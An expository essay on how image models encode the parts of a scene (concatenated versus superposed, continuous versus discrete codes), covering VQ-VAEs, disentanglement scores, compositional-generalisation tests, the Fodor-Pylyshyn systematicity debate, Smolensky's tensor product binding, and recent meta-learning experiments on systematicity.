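# Symbolic and continuous compositional representations in visual models, and whether compositional generalisation needs discrete symbols

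## Three ways to encode the parts of an image

A neural network for images turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation or code, which it uses for later computation. The representation is compositional when its structure reflects the image's parts. These parts can be whole objects, but they are more often properties of a scene, such as the colour of the floor and the shape of an object standing on it.

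Researchers are interested in such codes mainly because of the problem of new combinations. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) point out in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that a person who had never seen a purple giraffe could still recognise one, because that person already knows the colour and the animal. Neural networks often fail such tests. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a system needs discrete symbols to pass them or whether continuous quantities are enough. In computer vision, this disagreement becomes a choice about the format of the code.

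### One image, three codes

A factor of variation is a property that differs between images in a dataset. Shapes3D, a dataset of simple computer-generated scenes, has six: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape and viewing angle (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Disentangled Representation Learning*). Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, give the example of a Shapes3D image with a magenta floor, an orange wall and an aqua, oblong object. The examples below use these four factors and arbitrary numbers.

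A scalar-tokened representation encodes each factor as one number and lists the numbers in a fixed order. If the order is floor colour, wall colour, object colour and shape, an image might be encoded as (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7). Turning the floor blue changes only the first number.

A vector-tokened representation gives each factor a block of several numbers. With two numbers per block, the image might become (1, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0), where the bars are only there to show the block boundaries. A new floor colour changes the first block.

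A superposed representation has no blocks. Each factor's encoding is as long as the whole code, and the model adds the encodings together:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magenta floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| orange wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| aqua object | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| oblong shape | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
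| code (the sum) | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the bottom row, the sum, reaches the rest of the network. No number in it belongs to the floor alone, and a new floor colour can change all eight. The floor can still be recovered, because the first four numbers average 1 and the last four average 2, which gives back the floor's block (1, 2) from the vector-tokened code. This works because each of the other three encodings averages to zero over both halves. Smolensky's tensor product is the general method for building encodings that can be recovered from their sum.

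Sun and colleagues write all three formats as one formula:

ψ(x) = C(ψ₁(a₁), …, ψₙ(aₙ))

Here x is the image and a₁ to aₙ are its parts. Each function ψᵢ turns one part into a vector without regard to the others, and the composition function C joins the vectors into the code ψ(x). C is concatenation in scalar-tokened and vector-tokened representations and addition in superposed ones. Embedding each part separately may help a model generalise to new combinations, because the vector for a magenta floor is the same whatever stands on it.

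Concatenation is easy to undo, because the code can be cut at the known boundaries. Addition is generally harder to undo, because a sum of 7 might come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5. The parts of a superposed code can therefore be recovered only if their encodings are carefully chosen. Concatenation can also be written as addition. Padding the floor's block with zeros gives (1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), padding the wall's block gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and adding these to the other two blocks, padded in the same way, gives the vector-tokened code. Sun and colleagues prove the general version of this. In practice, the formats differ in whether the encodings of different parts overlap in the same positions.

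### Autoencoders and vector quantisation

Models usually learn these codes with an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses the image into a short code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that code alone. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so it needs no labels.

Training a model only to reconstruct images does not push it towards disentanglement, the property that each factor has its own separate part of the representation. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* that many sets of independent code values can fit the same images equally well, so the data cannot determine which set matches the true factors. Disentanglement therefore has to come from some extra pressure on the model.

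The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is the usual starting point. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of the code, its decoder works from a random sample, and the training loss penalises the encoder when its output distribution differs from a fixed bell curve. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a constant β greater than one. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) splits the average penalty into the amount of information the code carries about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the bell curve, whose dimensions are independent. A larger β pushes the code's dimensions towards independence, which helps disentanglement, but it also reduces the information in the code and blurs the reconstructions. The paper's model, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds a penalty on the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)),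 which measures how far the joint distribution of the code z is from the product of the distributions of its single dimensions. This quantity is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent.

All of these models produce continuous codes. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) showed how to train an autoencoder with discrete codes, called the VQ-VAE. The VQ-VAE has a codebook, a learned finite list of vectors, between its encoder and decoder. Suppose the codebook holds (1, 2), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 0), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 1.8). The model finds the nearest entry, (1, 2), and passes it to the decoder instead of the encoder's output. This rounding step is called vector quantisation.

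Rounding makes the encoder hard to train. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the loss, but a small change in the encoder's output usually doesn't change the rounded vector, so the gradient is usually zero. Van den Oord and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at the decoder's input and copies it to the encoder's output. If a smaller first number in the decoder's input would improve the reconstruction, training lowers the first number in the encoder's output, and after enough updates the output rounds to a different entry.

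The copied gradient skips the codebook, which needs a loss of its own. The full loss is

reconstruction error + ‖sg[zₑ] − e‖² + β‖zₑ − sg[e]‖²

where zₑ is the encoder's output, e is the nearest codebook entry, and sg tells the training procedure to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The middle term pulls the entry towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry so that it does not drift away. (This β has nothing to do with the β-VAE; van den Oord and colleagues set it to 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results.) Over training each entry comes to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes it.

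The straight-through shortcut gives all encoder outputs that round to the same codebook entry the same gradient from the reconstruction, wherever they lie relative to that entry. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, replace this shortcut with a rotation and rescaling that carries the encoder's output onto its entry, so the gradient depends on the angle between the two and their relative length. Across 11 ways of training a VQ-VAE, this improved the reconstructions and used more of the codebook.

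Even in the original version, discrete codes reduced image quality only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, van den Oord and colleagues' model needed 4.67 bits per dimension to describe an image (lower is better), compared with 4.51 for a continuous VAE with the same architecture and 5.14 for an earlier method with discrete codes. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, so these figures don't show how well either type of code works on new combinations.

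### Layout and discreteness

The examples so far mix two independent questions, whether each factor has its own place in the code (layout) and whether the values come from a finite set (discreteness). Van den Oord and colleagues compress a 128 × 128 photograph into a 32 × 32 grid of codebook entries, each chosen from 512 options. That code is discrete, but its positions correspond to places in the image, and none is reserved for colour or shape. FactorVAE, if training succeeds, gives each factor its own place, but the values can be any real number.

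Latent quantisation, from Hsu and colleagues, combines separate places with discrete values. Each position in the code has its own short list of single numbers, and the model rounds the position's value to the nearest one. Four positions with ten values each yield 10,000 possible codes from forty stored numbers. Superposed codes can also be discrete or continuous. If every encoding in a sum comes from a finite list, the sum can take only finitely many values. Soft TPR, from Sun and colleagues, produces a continuous vector close to such a sum.

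| | Continuous values | Values from a finite set |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor in its own place | FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) | Latent quantisation (Hsu and colleagues) |
| All factors summed in one vector | Soft TPR code (Sun and colleagues) | Exact sum of codebook entries (Sun and colleagues) |

The word "symbolic" is used for both a row and a column of this table. Sun and colleagues call a representation symbolic when C is concatenation, so that each part has its own slot, like the letters of a word. Van den Oord and colleagues associate symbolic representations with the compression that discrete values bring. FactorVAE, which concatenates real numbers, is symbolic in the first sense but not the second. The label "fully continuous", which Sun and colleagues give to their own codes, is ambiguous in the same way. Most of the rival codes that they call symbolic also take continuous values, so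 comparing the two mainly tests layout.

Kim and Mnih give early evidence of why discreteness might matter separately. On dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, neither FactorVAE nor β-VAE reliably captured shape, the dataset's only inherently discrete factor, and Kim and Mnih partly blamed the continuous code. They also trained an image generator, InfoWGAN-GP, with four continuous code values and one discrete value with three settings, one for each shape. The generator learned only size and tended to encode position in the discrete value. The experiment was weak because they did little tuning of the generator's architecture, but it suggests that a discrete code value won't necessarily capture a discrete factor.

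### The datasets

Tests of these formats need images whose factors are known exactly. dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D are among the datasets that recur. Kim and Mnih describe the make-up of dSprites and Shapes3D. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects on a robotic arm and simulated images of the same set-up. *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020) lists MPI3D's factors.

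| Dataset | Content | Factors, with number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | One flat shape | Shape 3, size 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | One object in a coloured room | Floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, size 8, shape 4, viewing angle 15 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | One object on a robotic arm | Object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm rotations of 40 each | 1,036,800 |

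Cars3D, the fourth, shows models of cars from different angles.

In each row of the table, the number of images is the product of the numbers of values the factors can take, so every combination appears once. Each factor has a short list of values, even rotation, which changes in fixed steps, so a discrete code could in principle describe these images without losing information. That isn't guaranteed for photographs, where light and angle vary continuously. Discrete codes may succeed on these datasets partly because the factors are discrete.

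### Combinations held out of training

Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of factor values that are each familiar from training. The usual test leaves some combinations out of the training images and evaluates the model on them. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) formally requires that no combination have non-zero probability in both training and testing. In its Shapes3D example, an image of a small blue cube tests compositional generalisation only if training contained no small blue cubes. Training must still contain small things, blue things and cubes.

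Leaving one combination of three values out of training, such as small blue cubes, is a mild test, because the training images may still include small orange cubes and larger blue cubes. A harsher test also removes pairs, so that training includes no small cubes of any colour. A model that encodes shape and size as a single feature can pass the mild test, because its training included that pair, but it has no learned feature for a new pair. Camposampiero and colleagues measure the difference between the tests by how many relevant values a test image is guaranteed to share with its closest training image. They trained more than 5,000 models with full labels. Almost every model was perfect on combinations seen in training, and none did well on values absent from training. Between these extremes, accuracy usually fell as the number of shared values fell. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models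 scored close to 100% when test images were guaranteed to share at least two values with a training image, but performed poorly when only one was guaranteed.

Their results also include a comparison of layouts. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, got every factor right on 42% of held-out combinations in MPI3D. A version with a separate subnetwork for each factor got 71%, but used three to six times as many extra parameters.

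A random split is much easier than one that withholds a corner of the space of combinations. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) compares the two and reports large drops on the withheld corner. When each combination has several images, a random split puts practically every combination in both the training and test sets. Shapes3D has only one image of each full combination, so every test image is formally a new combination of six values. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) split Shapes3D randomly in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, with one image in ten for training. Even so, about 1,200 training images show any given floor colour together with any given shape. Each test image also has 51 neighbours that match it on five of the six factors, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is about 0.5%. A good score on this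 split shows that a model can fill small gaps in a well-covered space, which is a weaker result than handling a pair of values that never occurred together in training.

When the model learns without labels, the test needs a second stage. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) describes a procedure that trains the representation on unlabelled training images, freezes it, and fits a readout on a few labelled examples. The readout is a small model that predicts the factors from the frozen code. It is then tested on the test images, and its score depends on both the code and how easily a simple model can use it.

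### Scores for disentanglement

Many papers report a disentanglement score instead of, or alongside, a test on new combinations. The FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih introduced along with their model, is based on the idea that if one number in the code represents floor colour, it should stay constant when floor colour does. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the standard procedure for computing the score.

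1. Choose a factor at random, say floor colour, and fix it at a random value, say magenta.
2. Draw 64 images with that value while all other factors vary, and encode them.
3. Divide the variance of each code dimension by its variance over the whole dataset, and find the dimension that varies least.
4. Record that dimension together with the factor as one vote. Repeat 10,000 times.
5. Assign each dimension to the factor that it received most votes for, and count how often this assignment names the right factor on 5,000 fresh batches.

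The score is a proportion, and random guessing gets one divided by the number of factors (*Measuring Disentanglement*, 2020), or about 0.17 on Shapes3D and 0.14 on MPI3D. Kim and Mnih designed the score to fix a flaw in an older one, which could give 100% to a model that had missed one factor entirely.

To compute the DCI score, one trains a predictor for each factor, typically a set of decision trees, and measures how much it relies on each code dimension. This gives each dimension a distribution over factors. A dimension that matters only for floor colour has a distribution with zero entropy and scores 1, while a dimension that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The DCI score is the average over dimensions, weighted by how much each one matters overall. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, but a single DCI figure in a paper is usually the disentanglement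 score. InfoMEC, from Hsu and colleagues, is a set of three scores. Modularity measures whether each code dimension concerns one factor, explicitness measures whether a simple model can recover the factors from the code, and compactness measures whether each factor occupies few dimensions.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, class the FactorVAE and DCI scores as mainly measures of modularity. Both reward the layout in which each factor has its own place. The superposed code in the table of eight numbers would do badly if scored directly, since no number in it holds still when the floor does, although the floor's block is perfectly recoverable. Sun and colleagues accordingly convert their codes into exact sums of role and filler encodings before scoring them.

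Neither score measures performance on new combinations, which can improve even as a score falls. Yang and colleagues modified β-TCVAE, a relative of FactorVAE, to represent each factor with a vector instead of a single number. On Shapes3D, the average DCI score fell from 0.65 to 0.31, while the accuracy of a readout on unseen images rose from 0.47 to 0.98. Mahon and colleagues found that most disentanglement scores correlate with success on held-out combinations, but the models they tested generally did poorly at the task. They also showed how an entangled code can earn a high score. Two numbers in the code may together determine shape even if neither reveals anything about it alone, and a score computed from each number separately does not detect this.

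Even perfectly separated parts may not be enough for compositional generalisation. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave image generators the true horizontal and vertical position of a single bright spot as separate inputs, with no encoder. The generators still failed to draw the spot in regions left out of training, because their later layers mixed the two coordinates again. The generators succeeded when the researchers changed the architecture or the training data so that each coordinate had to be rendered in pixel form on its own before the network combined them.

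## The dispute over symbols and Smolensky's tensor products

The dispute over representational formats in image models came from psychology. In 1988, neural networks, which psychologists then called connectionist models, were becoming popular as theories of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked them that year in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They defended what they called the classical view, that the mind, like a digital computer, stores structured strings of symbols and rewrites them by rules.

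1. Thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think certain related things. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John".
2. This needs explaining, because minds could have worked differently. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know one of these sentences and not the other, since the entries in a phrase book are independent.
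3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means roughly the same thing in both.
4. Classical systems have such parts by construction. A machine that writes "A&B" on its tape has also written "A", because the shorter expression is literally a piece of the longer one. Its rules apply to the arrangement, so a rule that turns any expression of the form P&Q into P works for every P and Q.
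5. In a connectionist network, the only basic relation between units is that one excites or inhibits another. A unit labelled "A&B" can excite a unit labelled "A", but it does not contain it, and a network could easily have one unit without the other.
6. An engineer could build a network whose states do have parts and whose operations depend on how the parts are arranged. That network would merely implement a classical system. It would tell psychologists about the hardware, and the theory of thinking would still be the classical one.

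The later paper *Systematicity redux* condenses this into a dilemma in which a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so is not an alternative to one.

The same worry applies to images. If a network has one unit for red cubes and another for blue spheres, these units don't help it represent a blue cube. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise the linguistic version of this code, which has one feature for John as the lover and an unrelated one for John as the loved one.

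Even if their argument is sound, it supports separate places for the parts of a representation more strongly than it supports limiting the values of those parts to a finite list. A row of real numbers, one for each factor of variation, contains its parts just as literally as "A&B" contains "A". The need for discreteness comes from the rules, because applying a rule for expressions of the form P&Q requires a definite answer about whether an expression has that form.

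Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, denied Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that connectionists avoid structured representations, and pointed to several researchers who had tried to build them into networks. Other critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Paul Smolensky gave the most detailed reply. He agreed that a good theory needs structured parts, and showed how a network could represent them without giving each its own units.

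### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) describes a structure as a set of roles and fillers. A role is a position in the structure, and a filler is whatever occupies it. In the word "cat", the role "first letter" has the filler "c". For images, Sun and colleagues treat the factors as roles and their values as fillers, so the role "object colour" might have the filler "red".

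A network needs a vector for each role and each filler, and some way to join them. Smolensky joins them with the tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. A filler with two numbers and a role with two numbers give a grid of four. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the grids:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

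For example, a red cube can be represented using the arbitrary vectors below. Each row of a grid corresponds to one number in the filler vector, and each column to one number in the role vector.

| Binding | Filler | Role | Grid, row by row |
|---|---|---|---|
| the colour is red | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | [[2, 0], [0, 0]] |
| the shape is cube | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | [[0, 0], [3, 3]] |
| red cube (the sum) | | | [[2, 0], [3, 3]] |

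Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding, and it requires another vector for each role. For colour this vector is (1, −1). Multiplying each row of the sum by it, number by number, and adding the products gives 2·1 + 0·(−1) = 2 for the top row and 3·1 + 3·(−1) = 0 for the bottom row. The result, (2, 0), is exactly the filler for red. The unbinding vector for shape is (0, 1), and the same calculation gives (0, 3), the filler for cube.

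The unbinding vector for colour, (1, −1), gives 1 when multiplied in this way with the colour role (1, 0) and 0 when multiplied with the shape role (1, 1). Applying it to the sum therefore keeps one copy of the colour filler and none of the shape filler. Smolensky proves that such vectors exist whenever each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The unbinding vectors are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the role vectors.

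The eight-number code for the magenta floor, orange wall, aqua object and oblong shape was also a tensor product. Its four roles were (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). These are perpendicular to one another, so dividing each role by four gives its unbinding vector. For the floor, whose role is (1, 1, 1, 1), unbinding means averaging each half of the code.

When roles are not perpendicular, using a role in place of its unbinding vector mixes other fillers into the result. Applying the colour role (1, 0) to the red cube gives (2, 3), which is red plus a full copy of cube. Smolensky calls this intrusion, and shows that its size depends on the angle between the two roles and on their lengths.

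A network can hold more roles than it has role dimensions if small intrusions are acceptable. If the roles are random unit vectors with N dimensions, the average size of an intrusion is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). For N = 100 this is 0.08, so a structure needs about 13 filled roles before the expected total of the intrusions equals the correct signal. Smolensky notes that this estimate is too low because intrusions of opposite sign partly cancel. By contrast, a concatenated code with 100 slots stores 100 fillers perfectly but has no room for another.

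### Concatenation as a special case

Suppose the colour role is (1, 0) and the shape role is (0, 1). Such vectors, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are called one-hot. The grid for the red cube is then [[2, 0], [0, 3]], with the filler for red in the left column and the filler for cube in the right. Reading it column by column gives the vector-tokened code (2, 0 | 0, 3), which has one block for each factor. Concatenation is therefore the tensor product with one-hot roles. Smolensky calls such codes "role registers" and shows that nearly all earlier network codes for structured data were special cases of the tensor product.

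Reading the original grid for the red cube by columns gives (2, 3 | 0, 3). The first block is the sum of the two fillers, and the second block is the cube filler alone. In general, each column is a weighted sum of the fillers, and the weights come from the role vectors. If F is the matrix with the fillers as its columns and R is the matrix with the roles as its columns, then

S = F Rᵀ

where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns swapped. F contains exactly the numbers of the concatenated code. When there are as many role dimensions as roles, and the roles are independent, R is a square matrix that has an inverse. Multiplying S by the inverse of Rᵀ returns F. A fixed linear map thus turns either code into the other, and nothing gets lost in either direction.

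Neither layout therefore holds more information when the fillers are the same and the codes have the same length. A filler with two numbers can vary in only two independent ways, however many positions the tensor product spreads it over. Concatenation therefore doesn't waste capacity by giving each factor only a share of the positions, as Sun and colleagues suspect it does. A linear readout, which only takes weighted sums of the code, can also compute the same functions from both codes, because its weights can include the linear map.

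The two layouts do differ in how a network learns and uses them. Smolensky points out that networks made only of linear units behave identically with either layout, except that damage to single units has different effects and the usual learning rules can learn different things. He adds that nonlinear units break the equivalence because they respond to single numbers, which the linear map mixes. Penalties that keep a readout's weights small can also favour one layout over the other.

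Sun and colleagues also expect a superposed code to be more robust to noise, but that depends on the kind of noise. If independent noise of equal strength affects every number, and the roles are perpendicular vectors of length one, the superposed code has no advantage because it is only a rotated copy of the concatenated one. In the red-cube example it does worse for colour, since recovering red means subtracting one noisy column from another, which doubles the variance of the error. Losing a single unit damages only one factor in a code with slots, while a superposed code spreads the damage across several. Whether that helps depends on the task, so it has to be tested by experiment. A fair experiment would keep the code length fixed, try more than one kind of readout and compare concatenation with exact tensor products, not with the approximate ones of Soft TPR.

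### Two objects and the cost of nesting

Exact unbinding requires each role to have a single filler, and a scene with two objects breaks this condition. Consider a red cube next to a blue sphere. The colour role now has two fillers, red and blue, and the shape role has cube and sphere. The sum is

(red + blue) ⊗ colour + (cube + sphere) ⊗ shape

and a blue cube next to a red sphere gives exactly the same sum. The code records which colours and shapes are present but not which colour goes with which shape. Smolensky describes the same confusion for letters: superposing the pairs "ab" and "cd", with first and second position as the roles, gives the same result as superposing "ad" and "cb".

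Smolensky solves the problem for the letters by changing the roles, for example by making "comes just before b" a role, so that neighbouring letters stay tied together. Another solution is to nest the grids, so that the grid for the red cube fills a role such as "left object" and the grid for the blue sphere fills the role "right object". Binding each grid to its role gives a larger grid, and the sum of the larger grids keeps the two objects apart.

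Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code. In the example, one object takes 2 × 2 = 4 numbers. Binding it to an object role with two numbers makes 8, and binding the pair of objects to a further role with two numbers makes 16. With fillers of d numbers and roles of m numbers, k levels of binding take d × mᵏ numbers. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus calculated the size of the code for sentences. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) reports his result that five levels of embedding would need about ten million units.

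Other binding methods avoid this growth. Circular convolution combines two vectors into one of the same length, but each recovered filler is noisy, and the noise builds up as the structure grows. Chuma and colleagues propose an operation on bit strings that keeps the size fixed and is exactly reversible, though collisions between stored items limit how much it can hold. They ran no experiments on cognitive tasks.

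The objection that tensor products grow too large with nesting doesn't apply to dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, because each image shows a single object that a flat list of factors can describe. With six factors and six role dimensions, a tensor product takes up exactly as much space as six concatenated blocks. Concatenated codes also grow with nesting, since a binary tree has twice as many leaves at each new level and each leaf needs its own slot. The objection matters for deeply nested sentences and for scenes whose objects have parts that themselves have parts.

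### Whether superposed parts can be causes

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, argue that Smolensky had not answered the challenge because the constituents of a tensor product are not really there. When a classical machine applies its rule to "A&B", the token "A" is on the tape and helps cause what happens next. The eight-number code for the Shapes3D scene is (4, 2, −2, 0, 4, 2, 2, 0), and the floor's filler, (1, 2), appears nowhere in it, because the network physically contains only the sum. On this view, the separate grids exist only in the mathematician's description, so they can't cause behaviour and therefore can't explain why thought is systematic.

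A second part of their case, according to Hadley, rests on a principle of nomological necessity, which requires systematicity to follow from the laws governing the architecture. Showing that some networks happen to be systematic would not be enough. Hadley adds that if Fodor and McLaughlin are right, it is doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's. Fodor (1997) returned to the dispute in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, where he described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees and wrote in the subtitle that the solution "still doesn't work".

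The philosopher Tim van Gelder had already addressed the attack on connectionism in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989). In 1990 he answered the demand that a representation literally contain its parts by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. In the concatenative kind, the whole contains tokens of its parts, as a written word contains its letters. The functional kind requires only general, reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole. Tensor products with independent roles are compositional in the functional sense. Van Gelder concluded that a network can have compositional representations without being classical.

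Their main disagreement is about what it takes for a part to have effects. If a unit in the network's next layer has the floor's unbinding vector as its weights, its activity changes when the floor goes from magenta to blue but not when the wall changes. In the ordinary sense of cause, the floor's colour affects this unit through the code. Each layer passes on weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer can use coordinates that separate the parts as easily as it can use the raw units. Single units have a special status only because nonlinear functions act on one unit at a time. It is therefore hard to maintain that superposed parts have no causal effects. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test in which editing a word's role inside a language model's vectors changed the output as if the input sentence had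 changed.

The point about necessity is harder to answer, because a tensor product allows any filler to occupy any role but doesn't force a network to learn vectors that make use of this. McCoy and colleagues give the example of word2vec, a model that stores one learned vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". This looks compositional, but the model is only a lookup table. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, the model would have had no trained vector for it, and the sum would not have led to the right word. In the same way, a network might develop compositional codes only for the combinations it has met. They cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object.

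The tensor product shows that a continuous network can hold structured parts, but not whether learning will reliably produce them. The philosophical paper *Connectionist Languages of Thought* finds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion is not refuted by the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's and van Gelder's.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

The dispute has since moved from what a network can represent to what it learns. In 2023 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented meta-learning for compositionality as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. In Lake and Baroni's method, each problem, or episode, has its own hidden grammar that translates made-up words into colours. In one episode "dax" might mean blue, and another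 word might mean "repeat what came before three times". The network receives 14 example translations and has to translate new strings without any change to its weights. After training on 100,000 episodes, the network did well on new ones, and Lake and Baroni reported that its systematic generalisation was comparable to people's.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks match people in compositionality, in producing new structures and in learning quickly, provided that both face the same tests. Their examples include a language model that wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and an image generator that drew a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. If networks can do these things, people's ability to do them is no longer good evidence that the mind runs on symbols.

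Griffiths and colleagues still use symbols at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system has to solve. Language, logic and programs are symbolic, and both people and networks learn to solve problems in these domains. Griffiths and colleagues use networks to describe how those problems are solved, which Marr called the algorithmic level. Fodor and Pylyshyn instead treated symbols as the process of thought and networks as the hardware that carries it out.

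In *Whither symbols*, Griffiths and colleagues also concede that training a new architecture on perfectly systematic data is not enough to make it systematic. They report that models handling images still sometimes attach properties to the wrong objects, or fail when a prompt combines many attributes or calls for a rare combination. They do not rule out that trained networks implement symbolic systems after all, though they expect the truth to lie somewhere between that and a complete absence of symbols. People make unsystematic errors too, so a network that makes the same errors may be a better model of people, but it is weaker evidence that practice produces systematic rules.

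Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity, and they base much of their case on Lake and Baroni's own network. Ignoring which word stood for which colour or operation, they found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. They also ran the published network ten times on each test question. Its accuracy was 41% on the worst episode and 52% and 54% on the next two. In the worst episode, one word doubled what came before it and another tripled it. The only example of the doubling word also contained the tripling word, and the network repeatedly tripled where it should have doubled.

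Three bad episodes in 200 are not much evidence against a method. As Woydt and colleagues read them, Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that training by association does not reliably make a network systematic. Testing this claim requires controlled changes to the task, and several of the same researchers later ran such a test. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, distinguish three levels of evidence. The weakest is accuracy on a benchmark. A stronger one is behaviour when the experimenter changes one feature of the task at a time. The strongest would be recovering the grammar itself from the network's internal state, which they did not attempt.

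They used Lake and Baroni's method to train a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Both networks reproduced all the example translations they received. Their results on new strings were as follows.

| Test | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 questions from the 200 benchmark episodes | 95.2% | 87.8% |
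| Strings of two words | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Strings of eight words, the longest in training | 64.5% | 10.5% |
| New pairings of familiar rule parts | 95% | 89% |
| Rules with one property that never occurred in training | 13–45% | 13–45% |

The benchmark scores are high partly because the benchmark is easy. Of the training questions, 76.5% involved at most one function, and four easy question types made up 74.2% of the validation set. A larger Transformer would not have fixed the remaining errors, since doubling its width from 128 to 256 raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points.

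The last two rows of the table test recombination and rule learning separately. The new rule appeared equally often in both tests. The networks applied a rule that paired a familiar left side with a familiar right side in a new way almost as well as rules whose form had occurred in training. They mostly failed when the rule placed the function word in a new position, took three arguments or ignored one. In another test, the examples jointly implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. Both networks reproduced every example but still translated "dax" on its own as a single colour, because every such word in training had stood for exactly one colour.

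Lake and Baroni had said that their method should work only within its training range, and rules of an unfamiliar form lie outside it. Willkomm and colleagues ran a further experiment inside that range. They showed the networks examples of two functions, f, which reverses its two arguments, and g, which keeps them in order, and examples of chains that combined the two. On chains of three applications of f, the Transformer was always right. On the chain f, g, f it was never right, and on g, f, g it was right 2.6% of the time. Yet when the researchers posed the inner and outer steps of the same chains as separate questions, with the same examples, it got both right in 98.8% and 100% of cases. Most of its wrong answers to f, g, f were the correct answers to f, f, f. A network released by Lake and Baroni showed the same pattern, even though its training had left out the deliberately human-like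 errors that might have explained it.

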